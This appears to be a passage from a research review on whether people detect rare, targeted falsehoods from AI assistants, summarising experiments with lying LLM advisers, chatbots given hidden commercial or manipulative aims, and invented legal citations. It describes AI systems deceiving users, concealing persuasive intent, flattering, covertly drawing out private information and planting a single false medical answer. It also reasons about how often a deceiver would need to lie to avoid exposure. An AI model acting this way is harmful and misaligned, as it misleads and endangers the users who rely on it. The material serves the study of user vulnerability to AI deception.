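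A warning also seems to help, as Levine's theory would suggest. In *The design of phishing studies*, researchers told only half of 117 participants that the study tested their ability to identify phishing, and that half was significantly better at telling phishing from genuine emails. An assistant's unwarned users may therefore do worse than most experiments suggest. Many phishing experiments also use equal numbers of real and fake emails. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* explains that this is for a practical reason, since a realistic mix would require each participant to judge far more emails.

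This difficulty is even greater in studies of AI assistants. If 1 in 500 answers is false, a participant would have to read about 5,000 answers to see ten false ones, and by then they might miss falsehoods because they are bored rather than because falsehoods are rare.

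## Does a good track record make a false answer more persuasive?

Researchers can test whether a good track record makes falsehoods more persuasive without needing thousands of answers. They can give some people an assistant that has been right so far and others an assistant that has been wrong, then have both assistants argue for a false answer. If a good record does make falsehoods more persuasive, the assistant that has been right should persuade more people.

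Jones and colleagues, whose students noticed that an assistant was often wrong but couldn't tell whether it meant to mislead them, ran four experiments of this kind. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for each one before analysing any data.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates forwards (it moves forwards too). The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, and students got about half of them right, as they would have by guessing.

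Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model told to defend a particular answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

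The adviser agreed with the participant's original answer on two of the first four questions and disagreed on the other two, regardless of its record. Participants therefore couldn't recognise a bad adviser just by how often it disagreed with them. The instructions warned them that the adviser might not always be correct.

Jones and colleagues measured persuasion in two ways. Persuader success is the share of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer. Confidence change also counts participants who became less sure of their own answer without switching. It is half the distance a participant moves on a scale from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's answer). For example, someone who goes from 20% confident in their own answer to 60% confident in the adviser's moves from −20 to +60, which counts as 40 points.

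Some people who are unsure of an answer will change it for no particular reason, so persuader success needs a baseline. The researchers put the probability of a chance switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's original confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This probability ranges from zero for someone who was certain to one half for someone with no confidence.

### When people learn the right answers

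In the first experiment, participants received ground-truth feedback, meaning an outside source showed them the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about (21% confident on average), so about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

An adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 95% of people on the fifth. One that had been right on half of them persuaded 80%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. When the fifth answer was false, as it was for some participants, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 96% of people, compared with 71% for the one that had been right half the time. These two figures come from only 24 and 21 people, so the gap between them is uncertain.

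Participants resisted false answers no better than true ones. Across the three groups, advisers succeeded 82% of the time with a false answer and 76% with a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People were no more accurate on the fifth question after the conversations (47% correct) than before (51%).

These participants had seen the adviser make four errors in a row, with a correction after each, yet 61% still followed it on a question they knew little about.

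### When nobody tells them

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students but gave them no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. On the fifth question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, the one with the mixed record persuaded 88%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%.

Participants rejected some false answers. On the first question they discussed, before the adviser had a track record, 88% of those it disagreed with switched to its answer when that answer was true, and 54% did when it was false. People felt confident about the early questions, so many had some reason to resist. But those who rejected a false answer were no less likely to believe the adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

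A user could reject several false answers and still not recognise that the assistant is unreliable, because each disagreement might be the user's own mistake.

### A false answer against a firm belief

The third experiment comes closest to testing a rare, targeted falsehood. This time the fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the false answer. About 3% of people would have switched by chance. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, which ruled out the explanation that the earlier experiments had attracted different kinds of student.

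Some participants talked with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint that gave the adviser's answer without reasons. The table shows how many switched from a correct answer to the false one.

| The adviser's first four answers | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right, conversation | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong, conversation | 21% | 48% |
| All right, hint only | 25% | 19% |
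| All wrong, hint only | 6% | 16% |

Feedback exposed the constant liar, whose success rate in conversation was 48% without feedback and 21% with it. But feedback also confirmed that the other adviser had been right four times, and its success rate was 38% without feedback and 67% with it. Feedback protected people from constant lying, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to a single falsehood.

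The evidence for the second half of that statement is weaker. Jones and colleagues tested whether a good record mattered more with feedback than without it, and found that it clearly did. They also found a clear difference between 67% and 21%, but no clear difference between 38% and 48%. They did not report a test of 67% against 38%. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts that gap at about three standard errors, which would be unlikely by chance, but the comparison was made after the results were known.

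Participants also learned from the feedback that their confidence could be misplaced, because they had answered two of the first four questions confidently and incorrectly. This may have made them more willing to give up their belief on the fifth question. It can't be the whole explanation, because people with the constantly wrong adviser learned the same thing and became harder to persuade.

### Was it reasonable to believe the adviser?

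Following the adviser with the perfect record was sensible for most of these people. Across the four experiments, answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time.

Suppose that someone begins with no idea how accurate an adviser is and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After four right answers out of four, Bayes' rule gives a 5/6 probability that the next one will be right. The adviser then contradicts a belief that has a 45% chance of being wrong. If the two make their mistakes independently, the odds that the adviser is right are

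(5/6 × 0.45) to (1/6 × 0.55), or about 4 to 1.

After four wrong answers, the odds are about 6 to 1 against the adviser. So participants who got feedback adjusted their trust in the right direction in both cases. Those who believed the adviser with the perfect record had good reason to, but their good calibration did not protect them from accepting a false answer.

Deferring would be harder to justify outside these experiments, which used unusually tricky questions. People's firm beliefs about their own jobs or towns are presumably right much more than 55% of the time.

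A better record made each falsehood more persuasive, but it didn't make the adviser more harmful overall. In the conversations with feedback, the constantly wrong adviser disagreed with each participant twice on the early questions and persuaded them about half the time. Including the fifth question, it talked the average participant out of about 1.2 correct answers, compared with 0.67 for the adviser that lied once. Without feedback, the figures were about 1.4 and 0.4. The constantly wrong adviser also agreed with two of each participant's existing mistakes.

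When users got no feedback, an honest record did not detectably make a liar more persuasive in these experiments. Someone who wanted to mislead such users would therefore have no reason to lie less often in order to be more persuasive. The remaining reason to lie less often would be that each extra lie adds to the risk of exposure, as in Axelrod and Iliev's model.

### Why conversation adds to the effect

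Overall, 17% of people switched after a one-line hint, compared with 42% after a conversation. A good record with feedback also made hints more persuasive (25% against 6%), and Jones and colleagues found no clear difference in how much it helped the two formats. People may simply learn that a source is usually right, as they would with a reliable thermometer. A conversation would then add arguments, which persuade people whatever the source's record.

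Some of those arguments had little to do with the question. The researchers had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. Advisers that flattered participants succeeded more often, and flattery in the opening message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of success. The analysis adjusted for how the participant had opened the conversation, but flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but people who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not.

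### Human advisers with the same record

The fourth experiment compared a newer language model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice were adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Their adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and the adviser's answer to the fifth was equally likely to be true or false. Participants were again very confident in their own answer (90% on average).

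The AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Believing this didn't make them noticeably easier or harder to persuade, so the results don't show that people give machines more credit than humans for a good record.

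The quality of the explanations may matter more. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without understanding why it was right. Even when the answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A participant who heard this and then learned that the adviser's answer was correct might have thought the adviser was lucky. Participants estimated that human and AI advisers with perfect records had been wrong about equally often, but they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7).

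The AI's own mistakes were less obvious. When it defended a true answer, its false statements were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. Almost half came up on a single question, which asked people to compare the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size. The model repeatedly got the height of the shrunken Everest wrong, in one case giving it as 0.15 millimetres instead of about 0.04.

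### Trust that starts high

A good record can only persuade people who aren't already persuaded. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question, before it had any record. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose trust more than they gain it. They also say that their results don't support the concern that an occasionally unreliable model is especially harmful.

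That comparison probably understated the effect of a good record. About 80% of the advisers' first answers were true, compared with about half of their last ones, and true answers were easier to defend. When the researchers compared only answers that had been randomly assigned to be true or false, the AI's success rate rose from 74% on the first question to 90% after a perfect record. The increase was barely statistically significant, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the result weakened when they used all the first questions as the baseline.

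The experiments are easier to reconcile if the effect of a good track record depends on what the user already believes. When people were unsure of their own answer, nine in ten followed the adviser without any feedback, so a perfect record could hardly raise that share. Fewer than half followed it without feedback when they were 95% sure of their answer, so a confirmed record could raise the share much more.

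The user with the heart condition has no firm view about the new painkiller and might well believe the assistant on their first day using it. The track record matters more to a pharmacist who thinks the combination is dangerous and has to decide whether to trust the assistant over their own judgment.

### When the truth has an advantage

If true answers were much easier to defend than false ones, users would have some protection even against an assistant with an excellent record. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling the questions on which an adviser's record gave no clue to whether its current answer was true. On these questions, the AI persuaded 81% of people when its answer was true and 71% when it was false.

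Almost all of this difference came from confident people. The researchers estimated that the truth had an advantage of about one percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their original answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. People who were sure of a right answer were harder to mislead, while those who were unsure were about as easy to move toward a true answer as toward a false one.

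True answers also seemed to have an advantage only when people could discuss them with the model. When people saw only a hint, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. Arguing for a falsehood can produce contradictions that a confident listener notices, as when the model had to defend the claim that a sourdough starter that doubles daily and fills its jar on day 10 was half full on day 5.

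In this case the model often gave up. Across all the questions, AI advisers gave up on 8% of the false answers they had been told to defend but only one of 1,467 true ones, and an adviser that gave up rarely persuaded anyone. When the researchers left out those conversations, the overall advantage of truth shrank slightly and fell just short of statistical significance. This protection against false answers may also be weakening, because GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, sometimes gave up, but GPT-5, used in the fourth, never did in 702 conversations. The fourth experiment left out some of the hardest positions to defend, but on the questions it shared with the earlier experiments, GPT-4.5 had given up on about 5% of the false answers.

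The participants were no better at recognising intent. In the experiment without feedback, they rated the adviser that was always wrong as less likely to have made honest errors than the one that was wrong half the time (4.1 against 4.9 out of 7), but no more likely to have misled them deliberately. In the fourth experiment, people whose AI adviser had a mixed record rated the likelihood of error at 4.3 and of deliberate instruction at 4.8.

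### Judging an adviser without being told the answers

Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something about an adviser's quality even without feedback, because people had done so in earlier experiments with human or simulated human advisers.

In one of these, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people guessed the year of historical events and then saw an adviser's estimate. In such a task, people can sometimes recognise a poor adviser from the estimates. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450, or gives a range of 900 years, clearly knows little about it. A good estimate may also jog a person's own memory. A choice between two answers offers fewer of these clues, which may be one reason why Jones and colleagues got a different result. A fluent explanation can also make an implausible answer sound better.

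The same research found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. This is consistent with the results for AI advisers, which people trusted highly at first and much less after feedback showed them the advisers' errors.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, worked out how people might judge advisers when nobody tells them the answers. In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which box held more. They then heard the opinion of one of four simulated advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time, and the other two were right 60% of the time. Each adviser gave its opinion 100 times. Only half the participants got feedback.

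The better advisers had more influence in both groups. Participants without feedback could have managed this by noticing how often each adviser agreed with them. If a person is right with probability a, and an adviser is independently right with probability b, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The participants were correct about 71% of the time, so they would agree with an adviser who was correct 80% of the time on about 63% of trials, and with one who was correct 60% of the time on about 54%. They could tell the advisers apart better by giving more weight to trials where they felt sure. If you are certain you saw more dots on the left, an adviser who says there were more on the right is probably wrong.

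This method works poorly for an assistant's user. Someone who can only guess has an a of 0.5, and the formula then gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy. Agreement is therefore least informative on the subjects where people most need advice. Rare falsehoods also change the agreement rate too little for a user to detect them. A user who is right 90% of the time would agree with a perfect assistant on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and with one that is wrong once in 500 on 89.84%.

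In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy and found that agreement can also mislead people. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time, partly by repeating the participant's mistakes. Without feedback, people said they trusted the advisers who agreed with them, regardless of accuracy. Accuracy had some effect on their actual judgements, but agreement had a larger one. Agreement also somewhat swayed people who got feedback.

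An assistant could benefit from this without planning to. If it often confirms what users already think, they may come to trust it more than its accuracy justifies, and they would be unlikely to notice a falsehood they already believed.

Later research found similar but less consistent results. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people chose between advisers after getting to know them. With feedback, they overwhelmingly chose accurate advisers. Without it, they preferred both accuracy and agreement when counting dots but only agreement when dating events, and they had no clear preference between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them.

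People use advice imperfectly even when they get feedback. In the first experiment of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people learned about advisers only from feedback after each decision. Advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51%, but ideal use of the same advice would have raised it more. They improved most, by 16 percentage points, with an adviser who was more accurate than they were.

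### How rare have the errors been?

One false answer in five is far from rare, and four answers make a very short track record. Most participants were students at one American university. They had no money or health at stake and talked to the adviser for about a minute per question. Jones and colleagues note that months of real use could have quite different effects.

Other experiments have varied how often an AI is wrong, but their error rates were still high. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, so the lowest error rate was 10%. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

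People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. They noticed the difference in reliability but didn't respond to it very strongly. If only the tool's record had mattered, participants trying to maximize their average earnings should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But they also had to write the tool's instructions, and some may have doubted that they could do it well.

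Errors on easy diagrams did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones, so the earlier finding that failures on easy tasks damage trust more may not apply to every AI tool.

This experiment provides little evidence about hidden falsehoods because its errors were easy to see. Participants could compare each diagram with the sketch it was meant to match, and they then saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they knew that it sometimes did. By contrast, someone who has received one false answer about a medicine among ten true ones may think that all eleven were true.

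In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a hidden change in an assistant's behaviour. Fifteen people set up a work computer with help from a security chatbot, which gave sound advice on the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

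Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. They were most suspicious of advice to leave the disk unencrypted or turn off the screen lock, which went against what they knew. They were more easily convinced that running several antivirus programs at once was safer, because it seemed reasonable that one program would catch what another missed. (Running several at once was bad advice.)

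The study can't show whether the three good answers caused this trust, because it had no comparison group that didn't receive them. Participants also had no internet access, and the tasks told them to act on the chatbot's advice. The study's title, which quotes a participant, suggests that some people may have followed advice they didn't believe, which would be a problem with relying on the chatbot more than with detecting falsehoods.

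*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams with AI helpers abandoned a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The AI may also have been right in many of these cases, whereas in the experiments with a single adviser, it was wrong and argued against the participant every time. This difference in what each study counts explains much of the gap between the 1.7% and Jones and colleagues' 67%.

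When the AI helpers agreed on a wrong answer, they misled the quiz teams more than 10% of the time. This rate is fairer to compare with the 67% and is still far lower, which suggests that people in a less artificial setting can be harder to talk out of what they know. But several assistants that agree on a falsehood may be more convincing than one, which matters if they share the same altered model or rely on the same planted web page.

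A direct test of sparse falsehoods would show one group perhaps 100 or 500 verified true answers before a false one, and compare that group with people who had seen a few errors among the earlier answers. It would need many participants, because most people may believe the false answer whatever the track record. If a longer record raised acceptance from 90% to 95%, the test would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

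## Do users notice when a chatbot misleads them on purpose?

Jones and colleagues warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong, but people who ask an assistant about a book, a job or their savings usually get no such warning. In several experiments, researchers have given chatbots a hidden aim and observed how unsuspecting users responded.

An experiment with a deliberately misleading chatbot can measure how much the chatbot influenced people, whether they sensed that something was wrong, and whether they could say what it was. These results can differ a lot, and few of the studies report all three.

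### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much people changed their ratings of headlines after seeing an AI's verdict. The 589 participants each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), giving 11,780 observations. After each rating, the AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. Each participant saw honest verdicts on some headlines and deceptive verdicts on others.

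The table shows the average final ratings implied by the study's regression.

| What the AI gave | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.6 | 2.4 |

When people saw a deceptive verdict, they found false headlines almost as believable as true ones. When the verdict came with an explanation, people found the false headlines slightly more believable than the true ones.

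Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points further than honest ones did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing than the truth. Honest explanations probably confirmed what many people already thought, which left them little to change, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. In a fairer comparison, deceptive explanations moved people about a quarter of a point further in the wrong direction than deceptive verdicts given without an explanation.

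Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines. A deceptive verdict alone led them to rate false statements as more believable than true ones (about 3.5 against 2.4), and explanations made no clear difference. They may have known so little about the trivia that they took the AI's word for it, as the user with the heart condition might.

Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For example, an AI might say that a café chain is closing all its shops because coffee prices have risen, but a rise in prices wouldn't show that the shops are closing. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the AI's deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Invalid explanations seem to have misled people about as much as a verdict with no explanation. Validity made no clear difference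 when the AI argued that a true headline was false.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help against careless falsehoods, but a false claim can easily be supported by a valid argument. For example, "This painkiller is safe with your heart drug because the two don't interact" is logical even if the drugs do interact, and a patient can find the error only by knowing or checking that they do.

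The study did not report whether participants suspected the AI of deceiving them. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less likely to be misled. People who said they knew more about a false headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

### A bookseller with a hidden aim

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured all three results. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

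Some participants used a search engine or chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Others used a chatbot that the researchers had told to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, and in one group they also told it to hide the persuasion. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured.

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were really sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. An average score of 17.9% therefore doesn't mean that 17.9% of people noticed the bias.

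| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | about 12% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | about 10% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

(The two approximate figures come from dividing the detection score by how accurately people in that group named sponsored books.)

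Most people who missed the persuasion did not sense any bias. People who did sense bias could usually say what it was. On average, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored when the chatbot persuaded openly, compared with 68.0% when it hid its intent. In the search group, the figure was 24.4%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The people who reported bias in the search group therefore seem to have been mostly guessing. About one person in ten may report bias in any system if a researcher asks. If so, the 14.6% rate in the concealed group overstates how many people the chatbot's behaviour made suspicious. The experiment can't settle this because every group saw some form of promotion. Without an honest chatbot for comparison, we can't measure the false alarm rate, which we need to calculate d′.

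The steering did these participants little harm. They could swap their book for $1, and the groups that had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, so most of those who had wanted their book still did. A patient who learned that an assistant had misled them about a drug would be unlikely to still want the drug.

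### The price of concealment

Hiding the chatbot's intent made its persuasion less noticeable but also less effective. Out of 1,000 customers, about 200 would choose a sponsored book by chance. Open persuasion led about 412 more to choose one, and 223 reported bias. With concealed persuasion, those numbers fell to about 207 and 146.

Concealment halved the extra sales but reduced the number of suspicious customers by only about a third. The seller gained 1.8 extra sales for each suspicious customer when persuasion was open and 1.4 when it was concealed. By this ratio, a bookseller would have no reason to conceal the persuasion. Concealment makes more sense for someone who wants to steer one particular person and must avoid making that person suspicious.

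The models' descriptions help explain the lost influence. When persuading openly, the models praised sponsored books, linked them to the customer's tastes and wrote about 67 more words about each one than about other books. They also raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly, and customers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the models did this. When told to hide their intent, the models almost stopped describing the alternatives flatly and used the other tactics less. Differences in wording and tactics accounted for over 90% of the gap in sales, but the researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused it.

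These results come from a single instruction to be subtle, and a seller who tested many versions might find one that reduced the chatbot's influence less. The researchers also ran the open and concealed versions in separate experiments, about three weeks apart, so some of the difference could come from differences between the two groups of participants.

Little of this persuasion required a provable lie. Descriptions of sponsored books were only about 3 percentage points more likely than those of other books to contain a claim that the catalogue contradicted, such as an invented award. But they were 43 points more likely to contain praise that the catalogue couldn't verify, such as claims about how critics had received a book. Some of that praise may also have been false, since the researchers didn't check it against any other source.

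### Why a "Sponsored" label changed so little

Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and displayed a "Sponsored" label beside those books. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who faced the same persuasion without a warning. The difference was not statistically significant. The warning and label could have had no effect or lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by as much as 12 percentage points, but that share clearly stayed far above 20%.

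The detection score rose only to 35.1%, which is surprisingly low given that every sponsored book was labelled. Some participants may not have counted openly labelled promotion as "bias". Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. The debriefing supports their explanation. People who had seen the labels were about as likely to give up their book afterwards as those who hadn't, so they seem to have learned something from the debriefing that they hadn't learned from the labels.

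A reader can also have good reason to ignore a sponsorship label, since the sponsored novel may still be the one they would most enjoy. But a patient who knew that a particular answer about a drug was false would know not to act on it. The label's weak effect is therefore poor evidence of how well a warning that identifies a false answer would work.

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested more personal questions than which novel to choose, such as whether to start investing or to put a career before quality of life. Each of the 1,035 participants exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o. In some groups, the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging overwork or pushing people to spend. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim.

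Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that overworking can improve life outcomes. When the model had a harmful hidden aim, ratings moved about 10 points in the intended direction. A beneficial aim had almost no effect, and with no hidden aim the average shift was 1.4 points. Giving the model details about the user's personality and values did not make it noticeably more persuasive.

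Ten points is a modest shift, and individual changes varied widely. The researchers suggest that the beneficial aims had less effect because many people already agreed with them. They also asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had seemed, but their March 2026 paper doesn't report the answers, so we can't tell whether anyone noticed the influence the experiment found.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether users notice. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that mixed manipulative messages with ordinary help. Its tactics included flattering the user, favouring a brand and slipping in something the user hadn't asked for. Participants could flag suspicious messages as they went.

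Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though most had some form of help spotting manipulation. Participants without help followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of their decisions. This design is closer to the case of rare falsehoods than the bookshop design is, because users had to pick out the bad messages from the good ones. But the manipulation was far more common than 1 message in 500.

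These figures may undercount the people who noticed a manipulative message, since some may not have flagged it. And because every group faced the same steering, the experiment doesn't show how many people would have made the same choices without it.

Participants most often noticed when the chatbot implied that it had human feelings or experiences, but the tactic still worked. They flagged it 14% of the time and excessive agreement and flattery only 4% of the time, yet they followed the chatbot's steering at similar rates for both, 73% and 77%. These rates cover all participants, so they don't show what people did after flagging a message. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering their shopping often chose the promoted product anyway.

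Users may mistake a chatbot's manipulation for good service. In *Power of Words* (2025), users did not notice that a chatbot was covertly drawing private information out of them, and they often took its tactics as signs of a capable, personalised assistant.

People notice manipulation more often when it is crude. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of a warning interface called DISARM. Pilot users often recognised an overtly manipulative chatbot unaided, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. Low detection rates in such studies therefore partly reflect how subtle the researchers made the chatbot.

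### Seeing the honest answer beside the misleading one

People can recognise much of this behaviour when they have something to compare it with. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people about 11 short conversations. For each conversation, participants saw a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same message, and said whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive.

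In one example, a user asks what colour of light would help them fall asleep. The neutral reply recommends warm colours, while the manipulative one adds a list of lamps with prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised the product promotion as manipulative, and 29 recognised a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. Only 17 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised a needlessly long reply.

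Participants tended to miss behaviour that seemed normal for a chatbot, such as politeness and support. In one example, a user says they have stopped taking their medication, and the chatbot congratulates them on their courage. One participant called this reply "heart-warming", although it endorsed a dangerous decision.

About nine in ten of Shi and colleagues' participants recognised product promotion, whereas 22.3% of Salvi and colleagues' customers reported bias under open persuasion. The studies differed in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause. Shi and colleagues' participants were all under 30, many of them studied computing, and the promotion they saw came in reply to a question that hadn't asked for products. Unlike ordinary users, they could also see an honest answer and had an interviewer asking them about manipulation.

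This comparison should help most with slant, because the user can see from the honest reply what the other one added or left out. It would help less with a false fact. If the two replies disagree about whether a painkiller is safe to take with a heart drug, the patient learns that at least one is wrong but not which. The patient would still have a reason to call a pharmacist.

### From a steered conversation to one false answer

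A chatbot that pursues its aim throughout a conversation gives the user several chances to notice. Suppose a conversation contains five slanted messages, each with the same independent chance of making the user suspicious. That chance would need to be about 5% for 22.3% of users to be suspicious by the end, as under open persuasion in the bookshop, and about 3% for the 14.6% under concealed persuasion. This rough illustration suggests that one slanted message among hundreds of honest ones would seldom arouse suspicion. The true chance could be lower, because some slant becomes visible only over several messages.

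In one respect, a false fact may be easier to catch than slant, because it can contradict something the user already knows or can check. Users can check a claim about a medicine with a pharmacist or in a leaflet, but they can't look up which novel they would most enjoy.

But a false fact may also be easier to hide. In the bookshop, stronger influence was harder to conceal because much of it came from extra praise and extra doubts, which customers could see. A false claim such as "This painkiller is safe with your heart drug" needs no persuasive language, so it may be just as effective in the same plain tone as the 499 true answers. Whoever planted it would still risk somebody checking the answer.

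The participants in these experiments also had no history with the chatbot. Salvi and colleagues point out that repeated use could make persuasion more effective as trust builds, or make users more sceptical. Jones and colleagues found that an accurate record made their adviser more persuasive when people learned the right answers, but nobody in the bookshop could have learned whether earlier recommendations were honest. A regular customer might notice a familiar chatbot's sudden enthusiasm for one book, but a single false answer in its usual tone would not give them that clue.

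## Do users and professionals catch the occasional errors of working assistants?

Assistants also give false answers that nobody planted. These errors are the closest everyday counterpart to rare, targeted falsehoods, because people encounter them in real work, among mostly good answers.

Unintended errors are an imperfect guide to whether people would catch targeted falsehoods. They are probably easier to catch on average, because nobody selects them to be plausible or times them for when the user is in a hurry. But some, such as a wrong answer about a drug interaction, are just as hard to check as a deliberate falsehood.

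### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best public record of such errors. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent these, complete with names and page numbers. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

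The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth as of late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

Late entries may explain some of the fall. Of the 1,390 cases in the quarterly figures, 944 date from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If Charlotin counted in the same way throughout, he added about 230 of the older cases after the year ended, and the counts for the latest quarters may rise too.

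Newer models don't always make fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. In early versions, about 25% were invented or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% in a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Later models may well do better.

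If errors are independent, a filing with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one error even at the lowest of these rates, 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. Early versions mostly cited landmark cases, which a lawyer might recognise from memory. Newer versions cite more cases per document, including many that few lawyers have heard of.

### Who notices

In the first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find the decisions cited against the airline. *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations* (Glynn, 2025) attributes the discovery partly to the adversarial legal system, which gives lawyers a strong incentive to find and read the cases their opponents cite. Academic peer reviewers have no such incentive. Glynn describes a published article whose editors later could not identify 18 of its 76 references.

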